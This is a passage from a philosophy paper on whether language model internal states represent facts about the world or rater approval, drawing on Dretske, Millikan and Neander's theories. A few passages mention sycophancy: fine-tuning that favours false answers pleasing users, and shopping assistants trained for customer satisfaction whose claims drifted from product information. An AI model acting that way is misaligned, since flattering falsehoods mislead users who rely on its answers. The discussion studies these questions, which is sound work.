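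Dretske's 1988 theory suggests what this relevance could be. Engineers arranged a pocket calculator's circuits so that its symbols would have the right effects. Those effects did not arise through feedback on what the symbols indicated. Developers who fine-tune a model choose the training method but don't decide which internal state should influence which answer, so Dretske's objection to calculators doesn't automatically apply to the model.

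Relevance might require more than this. Food matters to a hungry rat, but a high score only changes a language model's parameters. The score is a reward if a reward is whatever makes the behaviour it follows more likely, but not if a reward must also meet a need. In that case, fine-tuning would not be the kind of learning Dretske had in mind. The first definition fits his account of how a state comes to control behaviour, which doesn't depend on the reward being good for the animal.

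### A verdict on each test

Under a less strict notion of indication than Dretske's, some states that vary across many statements or objects do indicate conditions in the world, in domains where the text is reliable. Almost all of them would probably fail Dretske's strict definition. No state can vary with a single fact that never changes, so the model could represent such a fact only by combining other states.

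Nobody has shown that feedback in preference fine-tuning gives a state control over the model's behavior because of what the state indicates. This could happen when judges check the facts and the training questions separate what the state indicates from its other effects.

**Did this happen in the individual system's own learning?** Fine-tuning directly on rewards or preferences meets this requirement if a reward doesn't have to satisfy a need. A student model trained only to match its teachers' probabilities does not inherit their history of feedback, so it would have to qualify through its own training, in which success means matching the teachers.

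## On Millikan's theory, what consumes a language model's representations?

Dretske explains a state's content by what the state indicated when learning gave it control over behaviour. Ruth Millikan explains it by what had to be true for uses of the state to succeed. According to Metapsychology's review of her 2004 book *Varieties of Meaning*, Dretske assumes that the systems that make representations have the purpose of making signs that carry information. Millikan thinks they do make such signs when they work normally, but that this isn't their purpose. Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on Millikan's theory, but they are closer to Dretske in requiring a state to have the function of carrying information. To apply Millikan's own theory to a language model, we have to find something that uses the model's states and work out what it needs to succeed.

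### The bee dance

A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances. The angle of the dance gives the direction of the nectar relative to the sun, and the length of each run gives the distance. Other bees follow the dance and then fly to the nectar. The dancer is the producer, and the bees that follow the dance are the consumers.

Selection shaped the bees' dance together with other bees' response of flying to the place it indicates, because each is useful only given the other. Millikan calls the circumstances that explain past successes "Normal conditions", with a capital N because they don't have to be common. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan 1995) gives the example of the eyeblink reflex, which may go off uselessly many times for every time it keeps something out of the eye. Similarly, bees could go on dancing even if many flights ended at empty flowers, as long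 as enough of them ended at nectar.

Flights guided by the dance fed the hive because there was nectar where the dance placed it, so the dance represents nectar at that place. The location of the nectar varies with the dance, unlike background conditions such as the air. If a bee turns its dance by 30 degrees, the place it represents moves 30 degrees around the hive, and longer runs represent a place further away. Because of this mapping, even a dance that no bee has performed before has a definite content.

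Most prompts produce activations in a language model that never occurred in training. If these activations have functions, they need something like Millikan's derived functions, which new items get from the mechanism that produced them. For example, a chameleon's skin makes a new pattern to match its surroundings, and the pattern has the function of hiding the chameleon. Millikan adds in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) that such a mechanism sometimes works in unfavourable conditions and makes something that can't perform its function. A badly matched pattern still has the function of hiding the chameleon. A new activation could also have a function that it fails to perform, if the mechanism that produced it has the right history.

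### Signs that describe and direct

A grocery list can be instructions for what to buy or a record of what someone has bought. Millikan takes this example from Elizabeth Anscombe. When the list and the contents of the bag don't match, the mistake is in the bag if the list was for shopping, and in the list if it was a record. Millikan calls the shopping list a directive representation and the record a descriptive one.

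A directive representation has the function of guiding its user to bring about what it represents. A descriptive representation represents whatever must be true for its user to succeed when acting on it in the normal way. For example, someone who wants to stay dry and believes there is an umbrella in the hall closet will look in the closet, which works only if the umbrella is there.

Some representations both describe and direct. A hen's food call directs her chicks to come and eat, and it also describes where food is, since coming is useful only if there is food. The chicks don't need to form a belief about food and combine it with a desire to eat, because the call leads straight to the action. Millikan calls such signs pushmi-pullyu representations. She thinks they are more primitive than separate descriptions and directives, which are useful only to a creature that can combine them. The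 bee dance is another example, since it represents both where the nectar is and where to fly.

The state for size and distance could also be a pushmi-pullyu representation. It may both describe something as too small to see and direct the rest of the network to deny that it is visible. Ward (2026) argues that we should attribute directive representations more sparingly than philosophers usually do. On Ward's account, a directive representation must help to explain how a system achieves an outcome under varying conditions, and must not be tied to any one behaviour. A state that only ever raised the probability of the word "no" would fail this test, but one that led to "no" after one question, "non" after another and a warning about a sailor's plans after a third would have a better claim to being directive.

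### Later layers of the network

Millikan seems not to have written about language models. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists no publication with language models in its title. Other philosophers have therefore had to work out what might consume a model's representations.

For Millikan, the consumer of a person's belief is the apparatus in that person for making decisions and guiding action, so a consumer can be inside the system that produces the representation. In a language model, early layers produce the state for size and distance, and later layers use it to raise or lower the logits of possible answers.

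Training shapes the two together, which we can show with a very small network. Suppose that a weight *a* turns a cue *x* in the text into a state *s*, and a later weight *c* turns the state into a logit *z*:

*s* = *ax*

*z* = *cs*

A small change in *a* changes *z* at the rate *cx*, and a small change in *c* changes it at the rate *ax*, so each weight's update depends on the other weight. If *x* is 1, *a* is 2 and *c* is 0.5, the update to *a* is proportional to 0.5 and the update to *c* to 2. If *c* were zero, nothing would use the state and training would not change *a*, just as selection would not favour dancing in a hive where no bee followed the dance.

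This may help explain why Du and colleagues often failed when they patched activations from fine-tuned models into a base model, since the base model's later layers may depend on the particular way its own earlier layers encode information.

In pre-training, the later layers succeed when they make the actual next token more probable. Suppose the state is active in 100 passages about things that are too small to see, and the later layers raise the logit of "no" each time. In 70 passages the writer denies that the thing is visible, and in the other 30 the writer repeats the myth that it is. The later layers succeed only in the first 70, even though the thing is too small to see in all 100, because their success depends on what the writer says.

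This doesn't yet show that the state represents what the writer says, because a true representation can fail to help its consumer. A storm may keep bees from nectar that is exactly where the dance places it, and a misinformed writer might similarly keep the later layers from predicting the text. Cases where the later layers succeed even though the thing is visible are more revealing. Suppose most writers say that nobody can see Venus in daylight, although someone who knows where to look sometimes can. If the state is active for Venus, it helps predict what these writers say, but it is false if it means that Venus is too small to see. Bees, by contrast, can't collect nectar from a place that has none. So the condition common to all the successes in pre-training is a fact about the text. One could reply that cases like Venus are too rare to matter, since what people write usually follows the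 facts. Millikan's theory doesn't say exactly how rare they would have to be.

Preference fine-tuning changes what counts as success for the later layers. If the judges check the answers, they prefer "no" for the Great Wall and reject it for Venus. The successes now have in common that the object really is too small to see, which is a reason, on Millikan's theory, to say that the state represents this. But the successes also have the judges' approval in common, so a defender of the theory still needs a reason to say that the state represents the fact rather than the approval. If the judges don't check and share the common belief about Venus, they prefer "no" in both cases, and fine-tuning does not shift the state's content from what people say to what is visible.

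### The procedure that picks the next token

The procedure that draws the next token uses only the logits from the last layer, so the state for size and distance affects it only indirectly.

In a model with only pre-training, the logits could be pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe and direct. Suppose they give "no" a probability of 0.7. This describes how often people continue such a passage with "no", and it directs the sampling procedure to write "no" seven times out of ten. Both the description and the direction are about text. After fine-tuning, the probability might be 0.98, though people still write "no" only 70 per cent of the time. The logits would no longer describe the text accurately, and the new training doesn't reward them for doing so. They still direct the procedure to write "no", but this doesn't mean they describe the wall.

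The sampling procedure may not be a consumer in Millikan's sense. In reinforcement learning, rewards depend on the tokens it draws, so the network adapts to the procedure, but training doesn't change the procedure. Developers set it by hand, often dividing every logit by a number called the temperature before calculating the probabilities. If the temperature is 0.5 and there are only two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become about 0.84 and 0.16. If developers choose this setting, training doesn't correct the procedure for departing from how people write. Any function the procedure has comes from the developers' purposes rather than from a shared history of selection with the network.

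### The reward model

A reward model is a poor candidate for the consumer of a language model's internal states. In the classic fine-tuning procedure, it receives only finished responses, not activations, and a chatbot can answer users without one.

A reward model is more like the scales a beekeeper might use to choose which colonies to breed from. The scales don't follow any dance, but they can affect what later dances represent. If the heaviest hives are the ones with the most honey, the keeper will breed from colonies whose dances lead to nectar. If bees can add as much weight by collecting water, the keeper may eventually have bees whose dances lead to ponds. The bees that follow the dances would still be the consumers, but their success would depend on finding water, so the dances would represent water.

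A reward model can likewise change what the later layers need for success, even though it doesn't use any of the language model's states. What they need depends on whether the reward model favours answers for being true or for sounding confident.

DeepSeek's recent training is a partial exception, because the model being trained also scores its own responses. When it scores an answer about the Great Wall, its later layers may use its state for size and distance. But the consumer is still the later layers, which now have a second task.

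### The human reader

A sailor who asks a chatbot whether a lighthouse is visible from ten miles away may plan a night voyage around the answer. The plan works only if the lighthouse is visible from there, regardless of what other people have written about it or what a rater would have approved of. If the sailor is the consumer, the answer represents a fact about the lighthouse.

But the sailor uses a sentence, not an activation inside the network. Millikan's theory may allow the activation to have content too. She says that a state can have the function of helping to produce the later stages of a process, if the process itself has a function and the state's form depends on features of the environment. The state for size and distance might be a stage in a process that starts with the sailor's question and ends with a true belief about the lighthouse. For this to work, selection must have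 shaped the whole process, including the part in the reader.

Fine-tuning from human feedback supplies some of this history, because readers' judgments change the model. But a rater who ranks answers about a lighthouse doesn't have to sail past it, and can do the job well enough by satisfying the employer. Raters would be closer to the sailor's position if they judged advice by its outcome, an approach Liang and colleagues tested with simulated outcomes.

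Readers also shape models more than models shape readers. People learned to interpret English from other people, long before chatbots existed, though users may since have learned which of a chatbot's claims to trust. Many animal signals don't involve cooperation either, so some philosophers let the consumer alone determine content. On their view, one sign can mean different things to different consumers, so a model's answer could represent the lighthouse for the sailor and something else for another user. On Millikan's own theory, readers and models are a much less clear case than bees. A model's later layers are better candidates for consumers of the states that earlier layers produce, but their success depends on the world only to the extent that training makes it depend on the world.

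### Mallory's analysis of word embeddings

Mallory uses a consumer-based theory to work out what the vectors in Word2Vec represent. In an announcement for a talk on the subject, Mallory describes the algorithm as relatively straightforward, with no attention heads and no fine-tuning. This simplicity makes the consumer easier to identify.

One version of Word2Vec, called skip-gram, takes a word *w* and predicts which words occur near it. The probability it gives to a neighbour *n* is

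*p*(*n* | *w*) = exp(*u*ₙ · *v*ᵥᵥ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ · *v*ᵥᵥ)

Here *v*ᵥᵥ is the embedding of *w*, and *u*ₙ is a second vector that the network keeps for *n*. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results. The sum in the denominator covers every word in the vocabulary.

The output layer, which contains the *u* vectors, is the natural consumer of the embedding. Training adjusts the embeddings and the output layer together, and they succeed when they give a high probability to the words that occur near *w*. The output layer can succeed by using the embedding of "dog" only if "dog" occurs near the kinds of words that the embedding leads the layer to predict. This supports Mallory's conclusion that embeddings describe facts about the contexts of words.

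We can make these facts more precise. Grindrod cites a result by Levy and Goldberg (2014) that skip-gram embeddings implicitly encode a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*w*, *n*) = log [*p*(*w*, *n*) / (*p*(*w*) *p*(*n*))]

Pointwise mutual information compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose "dog" has a probability of one in a thousand and "bark" one in ten thousand. By chance, they would form a pair one time in ten million. If they form a pair one time in a hundred thousand, that is a hundred times as often as chance predicts, and the measure is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. The calculation requires only these probabilities, not information about whether dogs bark.

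Mallory also argues that embeddings meet Millikan's requirement of a mapping between signs and situations, because transformations between embeddings correspond to transformations of what they represent. In Word2Vec, for example, the step from the vector for "man" to the vector for "woman" has roughly the same direction and length as the step from "king" to "queen". If embeddings describe contexts, this step corresponds to a change in the words' contexts, since "woman" and "queen" occur near "she" and "her" more often than "man" and "king" do. Similarly, turning a bee dance corresponds to moving the place it represents.

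Mallory's method should extend to larger networks, because it only requires identifying what uses a state and what explains the success of that use. The talk announcement mentions wider application as a secondary aim. One difficulty is deciding which parts of a network are the representations. In Word2Vec each word has one vector, though Mallory distinguishes the content of a whole embedding from the contents of its features. In a large language model, the representation could be a whole activation, a direction within it or a pattern across several layers, and each might have different consumers.

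The method used on Word2Vec extends to language models, but the conclusion doesn't automatically, because fine-tuning can give the consumers in a language model a standard of success other than predicting nearby words. To show that a particular state has come to represent the world, we would need to identify the later components that use it and test them with something like the shuffled-activation experiment.

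### Public language

Grindrod thinks it is a mistake to start with theories of mental content. Besides objecting that fine-tuning is marginal, Grindrod argues that the model's use of language is what needs explaining, so we should use theories of what makes language meaningful. One of these is Millikan's. She thinks words and grammatical forms have functions of their own, which don't depend on what the speaker has in mind on a particular occasion.

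On this theory, people keep using declarative sentences because hearers often respond by forming true beliefs. Hearers keep responding this way because enough of what they hear is true to be useful to them. Millikan's *The Language-Thought Partnership* (2001) compares this process to the way natural selection stabilises bee dances. On the same account, questions have the function of eliciting true answers, and commands have the function of getting hearers to comply. Human speakers and hearers were the producers and consumers that gave these kinds of sentence their functions.

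Grindrod argues that the sentences a language model writes belong to the same history of use as the sentences people write. Pre-training exposes the model to a long record of people using words for particular purposes. The model writes a word partly because of what speakers and hearers have used it for, so the word keeps its function. If ants happened to trace a word in sand, it would have no such function, because that history would play no part in explaining its shape.

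A bigram model, which predicts each word only from the word before it, is a harder comparison. Grindrod says that a bigram model captures only crude facts about why speakers use a word, while a language model picks up the factors that lead them to use it. This makes the difference a matter of degree, but Millikan's text suggests a clearer one. She says that people rarely copy whole sentences but do copy words and the grammatical patterns that contain them. A bigram model copies words but produces a long declarative sentence only by luck, whereas a language model reliably reproduces the declarative pattern, which on Millikan's theory has the function of producing true beliefs.

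Grindrod also applies Gareth Evans's account of names. On this account, people who knew Aristotle could add information to the shared practice of using his name, and everyone since has used the name by drawing on that information. Grindrod thinks that language models can use names in the second way, since they have stored much of the associated information. They can't add to the practice from their own acquaintance with the person, so they depend on people who could.

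This account doesn't need fine-tuning, but fine-tuning would make a model more like a human speaker. In pre-training, the model learns to reproduce sentences regardless of their effect on anyone. With human feedback, it learns to use some forms more often because of how readers responded to them. Those responses may give a sentence a second function that conflicts with its public one, as when training favours false answers that please users. Millikan describes a similar conflict in human lying, where a speaker's purpose goes against the function of the words. The sentence "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" keeps its public meaning, and is still false, even if a model writes it because users like to hear it.

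Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject this kind of conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a model's output can have literal meaning only if the model has certain intentions, which models can't plausibly have. Grindrod, drawing on Emma Borg, replies to this sort of argument that intentions may be needed for a linguistic convention to arise, but it doesn't follow that everyone who uses the convention needs them each time. This seems right for words with one settled meaning, but it is less clear for words such as "that", whose reference changes with the occasion and often seems to depend on what the speaker intends. Grindrod accepts that such words need much more work.

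If Grindrod is right, a model's answer about the Great Wall can be true or false whatever its internal states represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain the output's meaning by the content of the states that cause it, whereas Grindrod explains it by the history of the words. So the fact that a model's sentences mean something doesn't show that its states have content.

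## When several things explain the reward, which one does a state represent?

Suppose that fine-tuning strengthens a state because the state leads the model to answer "no" when an object is too small to see. In most training examples, the raters also believed that the object was too small to see, and the answer "no" got a high score. This history fits several descriptions of what the state is for, and each gives the state a different content. Philosophers call this problem functional indeterminacy. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, its significance is hard to exaggerate because it has done so much to suggest that naturalistic theories of content are doomed.

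### Flies, food and dark specks

The standard example is a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Jerry Fodor supposed, for the sake of argument, that all the flies around the frog are small, dark, moving things and that all the small, dark, moving things are flies. If snapping at flies helped frogs to survive, so did snapping at small, dark, moving things. We could therefore say that the frog's visual state has the function of detecting either one. Fodor objected that if the content depends on which description we choose, a theory that bases content on function hasn't explained content in natural terms.

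The choice also determines what counts as a mistake. When an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past the frog and the frog snaps at it, the frog's visual state is false if it means "fly" and true if it means "small, dark, moving thing".

The usual reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that a property is selected for only if it helps cause the selection. Hearts are for pumping and not for thumping because only the pumping helped animals survive. But this doesn't settle the frog's case, because both properties of the prey helped frogs survive. Frogs could find the prey only because it was small, dark and moving, and eating it kept them alive only because it was nutritious. Similarly, when raters check the facts, they approve of an answer because it is true, and it wins because they approve of it.

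### How far along the chain

Dretske's example of indeterminacy concerns a sequence of causes rather than several properties of one object. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen sediment they need. If somebody holds a bar magnet near them, they follow it upwards and die. The magnets seem to have misrepresented the direction of the sediment, but Dretske noticed that we could also say their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly.

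The magnets could represent the magnetic field, which is the proximal candidate, or the low oxygen, which is the distal one. Selection favoured indicating low oxygen, but the bacteria could do that only by indicating the field, so selection favoured indicating both. Vision raises the same problem. Light from a chair affects our eyes before we see the chair, but we see the chair, which is why we walk over and sit on it. A theory of content has to explain why our visual states represent the chair and not the light.

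In 1986 Dretske proposed that a creature can represent a distal condition only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it. If the bacteria had a light sensor as well, their state might just represent "magnetic north or dim light". But a creature that can always learn another sign has no fixed list of signs for its state to represent. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete when the creature dies. A language model's list is complete sooner, when its developers stop training it. Loewer suggested that Dretske might count the signs a creature could have learned, though he wasn't sure that this would work. If it does, it should also work for a model that developers could train further.

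### From the text to the score

For the state for size and distance, there are at least five candidates:

- **Text:** the prompt resembles passages in which writers deny that something is visible.
- **Score:** the reward model will score "no" above "yes".
- **Verdict:** a rater would prefer "no".
- **Belief:** the raters think that the object is too small to see.
- **Fact:** the object is too small to see.

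The text comes before the state, which becomes active as the model processes the prompt. The score comes after the state, because the reward model scores only finished answers. The fact influences both the text and the score, because it affected what people wrote and what raters believe, and those beliefs affected the verdicts that the reward model learned to predict. Direct preference optimisation has no score, so the recorded verdict takes its place.

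The fly, too, is both a cause of the frog's visual state, because it reflects the light that triggers it, and a source of the reward, because the frog eats it. But the fly feeds the frog directly, while the width of the Great Wall affects the model's reward only through people, so distal content is harder to defend for the model than for the frog.

If a state represented whatever best matched the reward, it would always represent the reward model's score. Suppose, for example, that training includes 100 yes-or-no questions. The higher-scoring answer differs from the raters' verdict on 4 of them, the verdict differs from what the raters believe on 6 others, and the belief is false on another 10. The higher-scoring answer then matches the score on all 100 questions, the verdict on 96, the belief on 90 and the fact on 80.

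That rule would also give absurd results for animals. Natural selection correlates more closely with the number of offspring than with flies or food, but nobody thinks the frog's visual state represents offspring. Any theory of content therefore needs a better rule than choosing the best match.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe an imaginary credit-scoring network that raises the same problem in a simpler form. Its programmers train it on millions of old cases until its scores resemble the ones human assessors gave. When it gives an applicant called Lucie a score of 550, the bank tells her that the number represents her credit-worthiness. But the training never checks the scores against loan repayments. If the assessors had underrated everyone who rents a home, the network would have learned to underrate them too. Its score for a reliable tenant would then be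 wrong about the tenant's credit-worthiness but right about what an assessor would have said.

### What activates the state

Neander's rule is that a state represents what selection favoured it for responding to. This excludes the score and the verdict, because a state can't respond to something that hasn't happened yet. It usually excludes the raters' beliefs too, since nothing in the prompt depends on them. The exception is when a rater talks with the model and reveals an opinion, as Anthropic's raters could. A state that responds to the user's opinion might then represent what the rater believes, roughly as one would expect in a sycophantic model.

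In other cases, Neander's rule implies that a state represents a fact only when the prompt reports it, as a real sailor's prompt might. Under this rule, then, a state sometimes represents the fact and often the text, but hardly ever approval.

Her way of excluding nearer causes is controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Price and Artiga doubt that it is consistent with the rest of her theory, and Schulte argues that it gives the wrong contents in some cases, perhaps including smell. Schulte's own version also requires that a constancy mechanism produce the state. For example, when a friend walks away from you, the image on your retina shrinks, but your friend doesn't seem to shrink, because your visual system corrects for the distance. A state that stays the same while the light reaching your eye changes is a good candidate for representing your friend's size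 rather than the light.

Schulte's account is about perception, but we can try a similar test on a language model. The state should stay the same whether the prompt puts the lighthouse ten miles or sixteen kilometres away, and whether the prompt is in English or French. It should change if "ten miles" becomes "two miles". Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that show some of this constancy, since they are active for the same concept in three languages. A state that passed the test would not represent any particular wording, so the rule favours the distance that the wordings have in common. The rule doesn't separate the actual distance from the distance people commonly believe it to be, because people can also put one belief into many words.

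### What the state achieves

Paul Pietroski invented a species called the kimu to show how much depends on whether a theory of representation is based on a state's causes or its benefits. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy it, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, such as the rising sun. Selection favours the mutation only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Neander's theory the brain state represents red, but on Millikan's it represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski thinks Millikan's answer is implausible, because kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if somebody planted a red flag among them. Millikan accepts the answer and distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it. In a language model, patterns in the text correspond to red, and approval corresponds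 to safety from the snorf.

Millikan says that the frog represents food, rather than light from the prey, because the light doesn't feed the frog. On her theory, the content is a condition that explains success. Success is being fed for the frog and a high score for the later layers, so we have to ask why "no" scored well. The remaining candidates are the raters' dispositions to approve, their beliefs and the fact. Millikan's reasoning about light seems to count against the fact, since a true answer strengthens the state only if it scores well, and a false answer that scores well also strengthens it. But the high score is the success to be explained, not a condition that explains it. In the numerical example, belief has a slight advantage over the fact, since it matched the winning answer 90 times and the fact matched it only 80 times.

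Millikan's reply to another objection gives some support to taking the fact, rather than the raters' belief, as the content. Critics pointed out that an infected fly doesn't help a frog, so the content might have to be "food that isn't infected". Millikan answered that the frog's visual system isn't sensitive to anything that carries information about infection, so it can't have the function of producing states with that content. Similarly, for a state to represent what raters believe rather than what is true, the early layers should be sensitive to signs of the difference. Language models do have access to such signs, because many texts describe a claim as a popular myth. But if this particular state depends on size and distance, and the popularity of a claim has no effect on it, then it can't follow belief where belief departs from the facts. That is a reason not to take belief as its content.

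On Papineau's rule, a state represents the condition that ensures that the behaviour it causes performs the system's specific, or most immediate, function. This rule excludes approval, because an answer is accurate or inaccurate as soon as the model writes it, while the approval and the score come later. It needn't reduce the content to words either, because training favoured "yes" on other questions. However, an answer also agrees or disagrees with the raters' beliefs as soon as the model writes it, so the rule doesn't settle whether the state represents the fact or the raters' belief.

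Under Shea's rule, a state represents whatever explains why training stabilised the model's behaviour. Williams treats word statistics as a rival to the facts as that explanation, and raters' beliefs are another rival. The choice between facts and beliefs depends on why raters preferred "no" for the Great Wall and "yes" for a nearby lighthouse. If they looked up the answers, size and distance explain the whole pattern, including why the raters agreed, but if they relied on a shared myth, only their belief explains it. Shea's rule therefore favours the facts in some domains and raters' beliefs in others.

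Manolo Martínez's proposal about the frog leads to a similar answer. He thinks the frog's state represents the natural kind that explains why being small, dark, moving and nutritious so often go together, so its content is something like "there's a fly". Being too small to see isn't a natural kind, but we can borrow his idea that the content is whatever explains why the other candidates occur together. Where raters are well informed, the fact explains why belief, verdict and score agree, and none of these explains the fact. This seems the best reason to prefer the fact to approval, though only in such cases.

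### When the candidates disagree

The candidates are easiest to tell apart on questions where they favour different answers. In the table, each question after the one about the Great Wall breaks the connection between the fact and the score at a different point.

| Question | Fact | Belief | Verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could someone on the Moon see the Great Wall? | No | No | No | No |
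| Can anyone see Venus in daylight? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Is a sailor right to insist that he can see a lighthouse 60 miles away? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Could a person see a typical bacterium without a microscope? | No | No | No | Yes |

The raters share a mistake about Venus. They know the sailor is wrong but prefer the answer that humours him. The reward model scores a confident "yes" about the bacterium too highly.

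Asking a trained model these questions would not settle what its states represent. If the state that favours "no" is active for Venus, it could be misrepresenting Venus or correctly representing what the raters think. Similarly, when the kimu run to the red flag, they may be representing red correctly or be mistaken about the snorf.

Putting many such questions into the training would be more informative. Fact and belief would no longer always coincide, so we could find out which of them the surviving state had helped the model to match. Fodor's problem arises because two properties always occur together, so varied training data can solve it.

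Varied data can't solve the problem of distal content. However many questions the developers add, the facts affect training only through verdicts and scores, so no training run can show that a fact reinforced a state independently of any verdict. Deciding that the state represents the fact rather than an accurate verdict about it requires a rule such as Shea's.

Fact and approval conflicted in a real case, the shopping assistants that Liang and colleagues trained for customer satisfaction. The association between the assistants' claims and the product information, measured by Cramér's V (0 for no association, 1 for a perfect one), fell from 0.575 before training to 0.269 afterwards. The assistants seemed to keep the information itself, so training apparently didn't turn a state about products into a state about customers. Whichever states gained influence over the claims instead are better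 candidates for representing approval. When fact and approval conflict often enough, different states may come to represent them.

### Leaving the content open

In a footnote, Coelho Mollo and Millière call metaphysical worries about the determinacy of content misguided. They think these worries stop being a problem once we treat theories of content as scientific theories, meant to explain something. A scientist can then choose the content that best explains the behaviour under study. Neander argues this way about the frog. Research on vision explains how animals detect the visible features of objects, so "something small, dark and moving" is more useful to that research than "frog food".

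But the choice between fact and approval also matters for explanation. In their Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for neural networks should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible and help predict the effects of interventions. When a model denies that anyone can see Venus by day, its state is in error if it represents visibility but not if it represents common belief. To explain error, a theory must determine which of the two the state represents, at least in cases like this one.

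Fodor's objection also applies here. If a researcher's interests determine what a state represents, the state has content only relative to an interpreter, but the grounding problem was about whether a model's states could have content without one. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that our interests determine only which success we want to explain, and that the training history determines what explains it. This answer is reasonable, but it works only where the history supports one candidate over the others.

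They also suggest in the post that a model's contents may be partly or wholly "alien", because its training is so unlike anything in human history. For example, a state that was active for the Great Wall and Venus, but not for the sailor's lighthouse or the bacterium, would fit the scores in the table perfectly, and English has no word for what the Great Wall and Venus have in common here. The state could still represent what they have in common, just as a frog may represent the category of frog food even though people have little use for it.

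We could invent an alien content for any training history by listing whatever happened to earn a reward. The state would then never have been wrong during training, and the disjunction problem would return. To take an alien content seriously, we would need evidence that the state responds to new cases as we would expect if it had that content, and that changing the state changes the model's answers accordingly. Even then, the content might be an unfamiliar way of grouping either objects or raters' reactions, so the suggestion doesn't tell us whether a state is about the world or about approval.

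Some philosophers accept that content can be indeterminate. Daniel Dennett sees no problem in it, and Bergman compares the frog's case to vagueness. Some indeterminacy is harmless. Fodor complained that selection can't distinguish being triangular from being trilateral, since every closed figure with three angles has three straight sides. Training may likewise be unable to distinguish "too small to see" from "covers too small an angle to see". A state whose content is indeterminate between the two is still about objects and how they look.

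Indeterminacy between the fact and the raters' belief about it is a more serious problem. A theory that accepts this indeterminacy can still say that the state is about something outside language, but not that it is about the wall rather than the raters' opinions of the wall. Coelho Mollo and Millière need the stronger claim, because they say that success in their main example depends on whether the text corresponds to states of affairs.

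In some domains, the history of training can support the claim that a state misrepresents the world. Suppose the raters checked most of the answers about what is visible, and the state doesn't vary with signs of how popular a claim is. If the state later leads the model to say, falsely, that nobody can see Venus by day, the training history supports calling this a misrepresentation. If the raters relied on common opinion throughout, that history gives no more reason to say that the state was wrong about Venus than that it was right about what the raters would approve.

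## Can a manufactured model have functions of its own?

Raters who check answers against the facts connect fine-tuning to those facts, but somebody hired the raters, wrote their instructions and chose the questions. A car's fuel gauge also tracks a fact, the amount of fuel in the tank, but a needle position means "half full" only because engineers assigned it that meaning. If a language model's states got their content this way, that content would depend on people as much as the gauge's does.

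Coelho Mollo and Millière want to show something stronger, that a model's states have "intrinsic meaning", which is meaning they have whether or not anybody attributes it to them. This definition is less demanding than it sounds, because it excludes the output of a random sentence generator but includes the words people speak, even though the meaning of those words comes from the speakers' thoughts. A model's states could therefore get their functions from people and still have intrinsic meaning, as long as nobody has to interpret the states for them to have it.

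### Makers' intentions and successful copies

The simplest theory of artefacts is that a thing's function is whatever its maker meant it to do. This works well for a new kind of corkscrew that bends on its first cork. It is plainly a corkscrew that doesn't work, even though no earlier corkscrew of that design succeeded and it therefore has no history of selection.

Millikan accounts for such cases with derived functions. On her theory, an intention has the function of bringing about what the person intends, and a tool made to carry out that intention, such as the first corkscrew, derives its function from the intention. If the design works and people copy it for that reason, later corkscrews also have a direct function, which comes from the success of earlier ones.

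Some artefacts seem to have functions that nobody intended. Suppose a family of brewers stirs every batch with the same stick, because beer made without it turns out badly. None of them knows that the stick carries yeast from one batch to the next. Carrying yeast explains why they keep the stick, so it is a function of the stick in the same sense that pumping is a function of the heart. Longy (2007), in *Artifacts and Organisms*, argues that neither intentions alone nor selection alone can account for all artefact functions. She also rejects a theory that simply allows both, and proposes a single historical theory for artefacts and organisms.

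Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that AI systems undergo selection at least as much as other artefacts do, because developers make so many choices in designing them. They cite Artiga's *New Perspectives on Artifactual and Biological Functions* (2016), which compares what theories of the two kinds of function have to explain. But developers' choices give functions only to the things they choose between, such as two ways of arranging the layers. No developer chose the state for size and distance over some other state, so if it has a function of its own, that function has to come from training.

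### Selective breeding

People also arrange the selection when they breed animals. A pointer is a hunting dog that freezes when it smells a game bird. Suppose a state in the dog's brain causes the freezing, and early in the breed's history this state was often active for hedgehogs too. Of 100 young dogs, 50 have a variant that makes the state respond more selectively to birds. The breeder keeps the 40 dogs that led hunters to the most birds, and 30 of them have the variant, so its share rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

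After many generations, the state works as it does because it was active when a bird was near. The breeder doesn't have to know the state exists. If a dog freezes at a hedgehog, the state misrepresents, even if the hunter is fooled too.

Natural selection often depends on minds too. Peahens choose peacocks partly by their tails, and birds eat the moths they can see. The peacock's tail and the moth's colouring have their functions because of what other animals notice, but we don't think these functions belong to the peahens or the birds. It would be strange if a function became derivative just because the animal choosing was human.

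An important difference between fine-tuning and breeding is that selection in fine-tuning involves interpretation. A hunter can count birds without interpreting anything, but a rater has to read the model's answers. She prefers "no" as the answer to the question about the Great Wall because she knows what "no" means.

However, she interprets the sentence, not the state that helped to produce it. Parents who correct a child's speech also interpret the child's words, but this doesn't make the child's thoughts depend on anyone's interpretation. If everyone who could read English died, the state for size and distance would still have the history that gave it its function. The comparison with breeding therefore supports Coelho Mollo and Millière, since a function can depend on people for its origin without depending on them afterwards.

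### Deployment functions

In *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a talk on the July programme of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology conference (ESPP 2026), Williams argues that intentions should have a larger role. Etiological functions come from a thing's history, and metasemantics studies what gives something its content. Williams proposes that the content of a model's states depends on what he calls deployment functions.

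An AI system's deployment functions are the things people design, deploy or use it to do. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is one of the chatbot's functions, even if it was trained only to predict the next token.

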